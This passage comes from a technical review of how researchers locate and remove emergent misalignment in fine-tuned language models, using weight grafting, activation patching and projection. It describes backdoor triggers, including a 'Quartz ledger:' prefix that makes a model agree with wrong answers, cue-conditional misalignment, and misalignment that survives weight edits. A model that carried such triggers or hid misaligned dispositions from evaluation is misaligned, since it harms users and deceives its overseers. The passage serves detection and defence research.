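The averages for the 8B and 13B models were within about three points of these. Random lists of neurons would share far fewer, so the link between the neurons and the heads is probably real. But the two lists are not independent, because both depend on the same weight changes and the same target direction. A neuron with a large weight change that pushes the stream towards that direction is likely to rank high on both. A stronger test would graft the early neurons into the base model and hold the heads' outputs at their original values. If the behaviour disappeared, the signal would have to pass through those heads.

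The neurons after the middle layers don't fit a simple chain, because they were also necessary and fairly sufficient. Disabling them quickly destroyed performance, and restoring them recovered much more than restoring the later heads did. If they only acted on a signal that fine-tuned early neurons have to start, grafting them alone should achieve very little. The base model may already produce a weak version of the signal, which the later neurons can amplify.

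### Transplanting misalignment through activations

Most of the component-level evidence on emergent misalignment comes from experiments that change activations. Researchers have added a misalignment direction to an aligned model, removed it from a misaligned one, and swapped the outputs of individual attention heads.

Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to the residual stream of another model that shared its pre-training but not its fine-tuning. This is looser than activation patching, because it adds one fixed vector instead of replacing an activation with the first model's value on the same prompt. Averaged over three directions from separate training runs, the recipient gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. A fourth run produced too few misaligned answers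 to estimate a direction.

In a larger test of 2,000 answers, the rate of misaligned answers was 3.55% with the misalignment direction, 0.90% with a random one and 0.55% with nothing added. A sentiment direction, which is meaningful but unrelated to misalignment, gave 0.38% in a test of 800 answers. The misaligned answers covered all eight questions. Counting only coherent answers raised the 3.55% to 4.92%, which implies that more than a quarter of the answers were incoherent. The injection therefore has a specific but small effect on misalignment, and it noticeably reduces coherence.

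Nadaf got a much larger effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by adding a persona direction computed from that model before any harmful training. As the strength increased, misalignment rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, compared with 27.7% for a misaligned fine-tune. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect at any strength. So the original weights can already turn this activation into harmful answers, and fine-tuning doesn't have to build that ability.

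A graft could not have shown this because it needs a fine-tuned model to copy from. Injecting a direction can show what the base model would do if something pushed its activations that way, but not which weights push them that way after fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt ran the opposite test on a 32B model they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations in the most effective group of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, with coherence unchanged. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%, and removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code didn't lower it either. Removing the model's own direction in every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, but coherence fell too. Because their rates count incoherent answers as not misaligned, the lost coherence may account for some of the extra reduction.

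Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of single attention heads from three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into the base model. They looked for the heads that moved the residual stream at one layer furthest towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the base model's outputs while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers.

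| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned | Five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers. Coherence didn't fall in any of the three models, so the heads matter. But the rates come from only nine questions, with 16 answers each, and the advantage over random heads in the medical model could be as small as two points.

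The experiment can't establish that fine-tuning stored the misalignment in those five heads. Each replacement output came from a base model reading the same text, so it undid both the change in the head's weights and the change in its input. Either could be responsible, because the fine-tuning used rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices. Resetting only the weights of the five heads would separate the two. If misalignment in the financial model then stayed near 50%, the heads would be passing on changes made elsewhere.

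The same heads also had less effect when patched the other way. Copying their fine-tuned outputs into the base model during the prompt closed 22% of the gap along the misalignment direction for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. These are internal scores from the last prompt token, so they don't show whether the base model would have given harmful answers. But they resemble the result for instruction following, where disabling a few heads did a lot of damage and restoring them recovered much less.

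Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. On average, a donor's outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for prepared misaligned answers, so the heads' outputs are partly interchangeable. The heads' weight changes could still be very different, since similar inputs from earlier layers might make even unchanged heads behave alike.

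In an informal experiment on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model raised the number of safe answers to 36 medical questions from 3 to 27, close to the original model's 30. A second test suggests how misleading an internal score can be. Adding a direction taken from the difference between the two models to the original model wiped out its preference for safe answers on a multiple-choice test. Yet when the model wrote its own answers, 9 out of 15 were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 with a random direction. The adapter's largest changes also weren't in the components whose outputs mattered most (the rank correlation was −0.17). The experiment used one training run and tested only narrow medical harm, so its numbers are rough.

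### Blocking a direction in activations and in weights

Nadaf's training experiments show the difference between the two kinds of intervention most clearly. They use the persona subspace described earlier, which distinguishes reckless speakers from careful ones.

In the first experiment, Nadaf removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the subspace, the operation is

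h ← h − QQᵀh

The operation zeroes the part of the residual stream h that lies in the subspace. Nadaf applied it at every token in layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48, removing at most four of 5,120 directions per layer. Because the operation is part of the network during training, the gradient can't pass through the removed directions either. After training, Nadaf switched it off and tested the model as usual.

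Misalignment was 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0% after fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed, across 2,100 answers from three training seeds. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left it at 27.5%. Misalignment was also 0.0% when Nadaf removed only the part of the persona subspace at right angles to a direction for ordinary assistant behaviour, so the subspace's overlap with that direction does not seem to explain the result.

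The second experiment applied the same projection to the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that training couldn't change what they write into the subspace. This restriction had almost no effect on misalignment.

The two-bracket derivation, taken in the other order, explains how both results can be true. Let W be one of these matrices and x its input. Fine-tuning changes what the matrix writes into the subspace by

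Qᵀ(W_ft x_ft − W_base x_base) = Qᵀ(W_ft − W_base)x_ft + QᵀW_base(x_ft − x_base)

The gradient projection keeps the first term at zero but doesn't restrict the second, in which the matrix's original weights write into the subspace because their input has changed. Training can change that input by updating an earlier layer to write along any direction outside the subspace. The activation projection removes both terms because it clears the subspace no matter which weights wrote there.

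Nadaf trained adapters on seven types of matrix in the activation experiment, but only on the two types that write to the residual stream in the gradient experiment. The comparison is therefore imperfect, because the runs differ in more than where he applied the projection. Each result still holds, since each experiment had its own unrestricted control.

It is also unclear what the activation projection prevented. The narrow behaviour, bad advice in the training domain, fell from 0.90 to zero, so the model stopped giving the bad advice it had trained on as well as avoiding harm in other subjects. Nadaf points out that the projection may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character at all. Alternatively, the model may have learned to give bad advice only while the subspace was cleared, and returned to its original careful persona when Nadaf switched the projection off. Testing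 the model with the projection left on would help distinguish between these explanations.

Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned did much less, lowering misalignment by 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace made almost no difference. Either the finished model can also express its misalignment through other directions, or removing the subspace from three layers after training is too weak. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation was similarly incomplete, removing about half of the misalignment in a different model.

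### Training against a direction can backfire

Removing a direction from a model's activations during training is quite different from pushing the model away from it. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the misalignment direction from its activations. This raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. Subtracting a random vector of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

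The researchers' explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the training answers are most likely when the activation has a value of 3 along the misalignment direction. If the researchers subtract 2 during training, the weights must produce 5 to reach 3, and they still produce 5 after training, when nothing is subtracted. Training can't compensate for a projection in this way, because a projection sets the value to zero no matter how much the weights produce.

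Pushing the same 7B model towards the direction while training it on insecure code didn't make it misaligned either, producing no more misalignment than a random push did. Adding a direction to a running model can therefore be enough to cause misaligned answers, even if adding it during training doesn't produce a misaligned model.

Other work supports the projection. Drake and Eberstadt describe a method by Helena Casademunt and colleagues that also removes chosen directions during fine-tuning and restores them for testing. The method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24B Mistral model. Penalizing misaligned activations seems less reliable than removing them. According to Nadaf, two other groups found that training worked around such penalties, in one case only during a second pass through the data.

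### Three weight edits after training

Nadaf also tried three ways of removing the disposition by editing weights after training, and all three failed. One was the reverse graft described earlier, which removed the persona subspace from each adapter's update and had no more effect than removing a random piece of the same size.

In another edit, Nadaf tried to reduce misalignment more than the ability to portray a misaligned character on request. Nadaf estimated a direction for each, took the portrayal direction out of the misalignment direction, and removed the remainder from the weights. If anything, the portrayal ability fell more than misalignment did, but the difference was within the noise, and the test had little power to detect a modest benefit.

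The remaining edit stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from writing into the persona subspace. To check whether the disposition was gone or only hidden, Nadaf injected the persona direction into the edited model at increasing strengths. Misaligned answers began to become more common at the same strength as in the unedited model, and then increased slightly faster. When Nadaf computed the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what they captured lay in the subspace the edit was meant to clear, so something the edit didn't change was presumably still writing there.

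The edited model's response to the injection doesn't prove that its misaligned disposition survived. Injecting this direction also makes the original model misaligned, although that model has no such disposition. Injection bypasses the weights that write the signal and tests only whether later layers respond to it, and they would still respond even if the edit had removed everything that fine-tuning added. The return of the persona directions is better evidence against the edit. The first reverse graft's lack of effect is better still, because that experiment measured misalignment without an injection.

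The three edits are also closely related, because they all used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes. Nadaf reports that the directions this method produces overlap with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. Together, the three failures are strong evidence against this method but much weaker evidence that no weight edit could work. All three results are based on the probabilities of prepared answers rather than a judge's ratings of generated text.

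### Matching the method to the question

Grafting is the more direct test of what fine-tuning changed, because it holds a component's input fixed and varies only its weights. Activation patching is better for finding which signals a running model depends on, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that a component may have inherited its signal from elsewhere. Running both on the same component is more informative than running either alone.

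| Effect of graft | Effect of patch | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component's own weight changes produce much of the behaviour |
| Small | Large | The component passes on changes made earlier, or needs them to work |
| Large | Small | In the fine-tuned model, a changed input offsets the component's weight change |
| Small | Small | The behaviour doesn't depend on this component, or needs others alongside it |

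The second row describes the middle-layer heads in Sun and colleagues' experiments. It may also describe the five heads that Haseeb and Tahir found, but patching alone can't show whether it does. Comparing the two methods requires the same behavioural measure for both. If a patch restores an internal direction and a graft fails to change the written answers, the results don't conflict, because they come from different measures.

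The choice also matters to a developer who wants to remove a disposition. If they control the running model, they can remove a direction from its activations without knowing which weights produce it, though this left about half to two-thirds of the misalignment in the two finished models described above. To release corrected weights, they need an edit that works without access to the activations.

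Projecting a direction out of the embeddings and out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream has the same effect as removing it from the activations at every layer, because no layer can then write along it. This edit changes what the base weights write as well as what fine-tuning added, whereas a reverse graft can return a model only to its base weights. If those weights already write along the misalignment direction whenever their input changes, resetting a few components may leave most of the signal in place.

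## What a graft proves: controls, interactions and inert changes

The experiment with CLIP and chart patterns showed that grafting a set of weights can recover most of a skill even when resetting the same weights makes no difference. How much one part of an update contributes depends on which other changes are already in the model.

### Parts that depend on each other

Suppose grafting two parts of an update, A and B, gives a recovery of 0.90. The rest of the update adds 0.10 whether or not A and B are present, so the whole update has a recovery of 1. The table shows two models that fit this description.

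| Test | Behaviour needs both parts | Either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Graft A alone | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Graft B alone | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Graft A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned model with A reset | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned model with B reset | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned model with both reset | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first model, grafting the parts one at a time identifies neither, even though resetting either one lowers recovery by 0.85. Either part of the second model can produce most of the behaviour alone, but resetting them one at a time identifies neither.

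The size of the interaction is

interaction = recovery(A and B) − recovery(A) − recovery(B)

The interaction is the joint score minus the sum of the two parts' separate scores. In the model where the behaviour needs both parts, the joint score is 0.90 and the separate scores add up to 0.10, so the interaction is +0.80. In the model where either part is enough, the joint score is also 0.90 but the separate scores add up to 1.70, so the interaction is −0.80. The interaction is zero only if each part contributes the same amount with or without the other.

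Averaging A's effect over the two grafting orders hides whether the behaviour needs both parts or either one is enough. If it needs both, A adds 0.05 when grafted first and 0.85 when grafted after B. If either is enough, A adds 0.85 when grafted first and 0.05 when grafted after B. The average is 0.45 in both cases.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same problem for activations and compares the two cases to AND and OR logic gates. Restoring a component in a corrupted run resembles a graft, and corrupting one in a clean run resembles a reverse graft. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a more general version that includes components whose effects add up. Restoring and corrupting can both recover these additive components, but restoring can't recover a complete AND gate and corrupting can't recover a complete OR gate.

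According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), redundancy is very common in neural networks. One sign is that developers can often prune them without losing much performance. A reverse graft with no effect is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning did nothing important to those weights.

When an update has three or more parts, grafting and resetting each part individually can still miss parts that matter. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever the model has any two of A, B and C. Grafting one part has no effect because one isn't enough, and resetting one has no effect because the other two remain. Only tests on pairs would reveal that the parts matter.

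Llama 3.2 3B has about 26 billion pairs of MLP neurons, too many to test one by one, so researchers have to test groups of neurons, and the result depends on how they choose the groups. In the first example, if A and B had been parts of a single component, grafting it would have given 0.90 in both models. Sun and colleagues therefore limit their claims about location to the size of component they grafted, a single head or neuron.

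### Controls

A graft may have high recovery for reasons other than the specific changes fine-tuning made to the grafted weights. Each control in the table helps rule out one false conclusion.

| Control | False conclusion |
|---|---|
| Random region of the same size in the same layers | The chosen weights are special, when any similar region would do |
| Random delta of the same length | The content of the change matters, when any change of that size has the effect |
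| Same region from a harmless fine-tune on matched data | The weights carry a harmful disposition, when they carry format, length or topic |
| Prompts not used to choose the region | The region carries the behaviour in general, when it only fits the selection prompts |
| Several training seeds | Fine-tuning usually puts the behaviour there, when one run did so by chance |
| Coherence check | The graft transfers or removes a disposition, when it breaks the model |

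The random region should also contain the same types of matrix as the chosen one. If the chosen weights are all in MLPs and the random ones are mostly in attention, a difference in results may only mean that changes to MLPs tend to have larger effects.

A random delta of equal length is a fairly weak control, because most random changes to a network have very little effect. When Drake and Eberstadt injected directions into activations, they therefore also tested a meaningful but unrelated direction, for sentiment. For a graft, the equivalent control is a delta from an unrelated fine-tune, rescaled to the same length.

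Matched harmless data isn't always available. Drake and Eberstadt had secure code and good medical advice as controls, but the financial and sports datasets came without harmless versions. Anyone grafting from models fine-tuned on those datasets would first have to write matching good advice.

Testing on new prompts matters because picking the best of many components favours those that scored well by chance. Suppose none of the 672 heads in Llama 3.2 3B has any effect, and each measured recovery has random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will typically be about 0.06, but the same head will score around zero on new prompts. Training a mask allows far more freedom to fit the original prompts than choosing among 672 heads does.

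In Drake and Eberstadt's work, an apparent effect of the training data disappeared with more seeds. In their first pair of full fine-tunes, the model trained on insecure code moved further from the misalignment direction than the one trained on secure code, with cosines that differed by 0.05. Over four seeds, the average difference was only 0.008, with a spread of 0.032.

Sampling more answers from the same model can't replace training with more seeds. When Drake and Eberstadt estimated the overlap between their code and medical misalignment directions, resampling the answers gave error bars only a few thousandths wide. But when they re-estimated the code direction from four separately trained models, the overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.30.

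Panigrahi and colleagues averaged most of their results over five random samples of the training data. Grafts from all five runs could have the same accuracy even if each run put the skill in different weights, so researchers need to compare the masks as well as the scores.

The coherence check matters for reverse grafts too. If the edit breaks a misaligned model, the misalignment rate can fall because garbled answers don't count as misaligned, and the edit will then look as if it removed the misalignment.

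### A partial graft is a model nobody trained

A graft may fail either because the grafted weights don't carry the behaviour or because they carry it but don't work with the base weights around them.

Suppose one component multiplies a signal by a and the next multiplies the result by b. In the base model both are 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Fine-tuning changes a to −1 and b to −2, and the output becomes 2. Grafting only a gives an output of −1, a recovery of −2, and grafting only b gives −2, a recovery of −3. Each half of the update makes the model worse than the base model, but grafting both gives a recovery of 1. A short fine-tune is unlikely to reverse signs completely, but smaller mismatches can do the same kind of damage.

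To check for this, a researcher can test the graft on a task that both the base and fine-tuned models do well, such as answering simple questions. If the graft can't do that either, its failure on the new skill is uninformative. The MLP graft in Shao and Wu's mathematics experiment would fail this check because it repeated the same few words.

A second check is to graft the same region from a harmless fine-tune. If that graft breaks too, the problem is probably where the researcher divided the network, not what the harmful data taught. The next step is to enlarge the region, for instance by adding the attention weights from the same layers. In the toy example, a graft that includes both a and b works perfectly.

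A successful graft is usually easier to interpret than a failed one, at least for skills, because mismatched weights are very unlikely to solve competition problems by accident. The difference is smaller for dispositions such as misalignment. A slightly damaged model may give careless or harmful advice in fluent sentences that will pass the coherence check. The graft from a harmless fine-tune is therefore a more important control for dispositions than for skills.

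### Internal changes with no effect on behaviour

Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's activations without producing the behaviour under study. Drake and Eberstadt found a clear case when they tested whether emergent misalignment is a loss of earlier safety training. They took the difference in average activations between the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and its raw pre-trained version, and used it as an axis. If fine-tuning erodes alignment, it should move the instruction-tuned model along this axis towards the raw one.

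Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on insecure or secure code, with a low-rank adapter or in full. The activations shifted in the negative direction along the axis whatever the training data, with a cosine of about −0.75 to −0.80 in all four cases. Only the adapter trained on insecure code made the model clearly misaligned, at a rate of 3.4%, compared with about 0.3% or less for the other three fine-tunes.

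Movement back towards the raw model made up 56% to 64% of the shift's squared length. Movement towards the misalignment direction, which distinguished the misaligned model, made up only about 1%. Scoring grafts by how much of the total internal change they restore would therefore mostly measure a change that harmless fine-tunes share.

Erosion may still contribute to misalignment in combination with another change. The misaligned model had moved along both directions, so misalignment might need both, like A and B in the first example. Adapters trained on insecure code also misaligned the raw pre-trained model, at a rate of 1.8%, with less movement along the axis. But the raw model has no safety training to lose, so this result doesn't settle whether erosion contributes. The movement was also measured in activations, and a direct test would graft the weight changes that produce each kind of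 movement.

A change can also be called inert only for the behaviours someone has measured. A model that scores near zero on the eight standard questions might still refuse fewer harmful requests or follow instructions less well.

### Behaviours that need a trigger

A graft can also look inert because the test prompts lack the cue that activates the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* describes whole fine-tunes that depend on a cue in this way. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a system prompt to instruct it to write each answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate was 22.3%.

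The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be an ordinary topic. Another GPT-4o model was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. It gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead. Further training on harmless chat doesn't reliably remove such behaviour. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained coding cues.

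Suppose someone grafts part of the update from the model trained on 20% insecure code and tests the result on only the standard questions. The fine-tuned model's rate on those questions is below 0.4%, so the graft has almost no gap to close and the measured recovery is mostly noise. With the coding prompt, the gap could be more than 20 points, depending on how the base model responds to the same prompt.

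The graft needs testing both with and without the cue. If the grafted model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time with the cue and almost never without it, the graft has carried over both the behaviour and its condition. If the rate is 20% in both cases, the graft carries the behaviour but not the part of the update that restricts it to the cue. If the model never gives misaligned answers, the graft may still contain the changes that detect the cue, but not those that produce the misaligned answers.

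This problem could affect Drake and Eberstadt's result for full fine-tuning on insecure code. Their eight questions don't mention code, so a misalignment rate near zero doesn't rule out misalignment that appears only with a coding cue. They did use the same plain-text prompt format as in training, which is a weak cue.

When the trigger is unknown, the training examples are a sensible place to look for test prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies models trained with inoculation prompting, which adds to each harmful example a statement that makes the behaviour seem acceptable. This is meant to make the model less likely to show the behaviour elsewhere. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's activations on them were closer to its activations on the inoculation statement. This similarity predicted a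 prompt's strength better than comparisons of the text alone. A researcher could rank candidate prompts this way before testing a graft, although a partial graft may not respond to exactly the same prompts as the fine-tuned model.

Experiments that graft or reset part of a fine-tune with a trigger are rare. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) studied models of up to half a billion weights that answer questions about capital cities. If the user suggests a wrong answer, the models agree with it when the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and otherwise give the right answer. Khilar could often identify part of the trigger phrase from a statistic computed on the early layers' weight changes.

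Resetting every weight that the statistic is computed from had almost no effect: the model still gave in to the user on 97% of triggered prompts. Khilar also reset whole blocks of layers. No block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, so testing only four layers at a time would have made every block look inert. But roughly the first eight layers together were necessary, though the number varied between models (7, 9 and 15 in three of them).

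Resetting the weights that mark the trigger can't show whether they do nothing or have a backup elsewhere in the network. Grafting them into the base model and testing it with the trigger would help to tell which is true. If the backdoor appeared, that would mean the weights have a backup.

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is?

Many researchers support a claim about which component of a model is responsible for a behaviour by editing that component. If the behaviour changes as predicted, they take this as evidence for the claim. Two papers dispute this inference.

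In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They also edited single MLP layers to make the model give a chosen false answer. If the layers where restoring activations helps most are the ones that store the fact, edits should work best in those layers.

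At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between the location result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location result raised this only to 94.8%. There was little variation to predict, because edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every layer tested except the last. But the location results were hardly better at predicting success in erasing or strengthening a fact, where they explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

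Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that only some happen to do so. If so, the measurements of location can still be correct, but they don't show where a researcher can change the model's answer, as the edits do.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding fixed vectors to those heads' outputs had made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch found that the same method worked much less well on random heads, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was localized in the selected heads.

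Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, 5 matched fine-tuning across all heads, though none of these 5 was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They conclude that a successful edit by itself is little or no evidence that the behavior is located in the edited heads.

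Each single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. It has 4,224 trainable numbers, so it can learn to respond to information that the chosen head doesn't carry. This makes it less surprising that several heads work equally well, but it still doesn't show that the 16 selected heads are special.

The objection applies only partly to grafts. Wang and Veitch trained new values for each location, so they measured what a location can do with the best possible change. A graft copies the values that fine-tuning left there. A random region's failure is informative because a graft is meant to test where this particular fine-tune put the skill, not where other training could have put it. Random regions did fail in Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments.

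The objection grows stronger the more freely the researcher can adjust the graft. Grafting a component chosen in advance leaves nothing to fit. Picking the best of 672 heads takes only about 9 bits to specify, a tiny fraction of what a trained mask can store. Amplifying a rank component adds another adjustable number. These grafts still use values from the fine-tune, but the selection or scaling may cause part of the effect, so they need stricter controls.

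Hase and colleagues' result also suggests that the weights that transfer a behaviour to the base model in a successful graft may not be the ones to edit to remove it. The best place to suppress the behaviour could even be a layer that fine-tuning never changed but that every version of the signal passes through.

Wang and Veitch distinguish showing that an edit at a location can change a behaviour from showing that the location is unique, or at least necessary. A successful graft falls between the two, since it shows that the fine-tune left enough of the behaviour there to transfer. To test for uniqueness, a researcher could exclude the first successful region and search the rest of the update for another of the same size. If the second region also had a recovery of 0.85, the fine-tune would have left the behaviour in at least two places.
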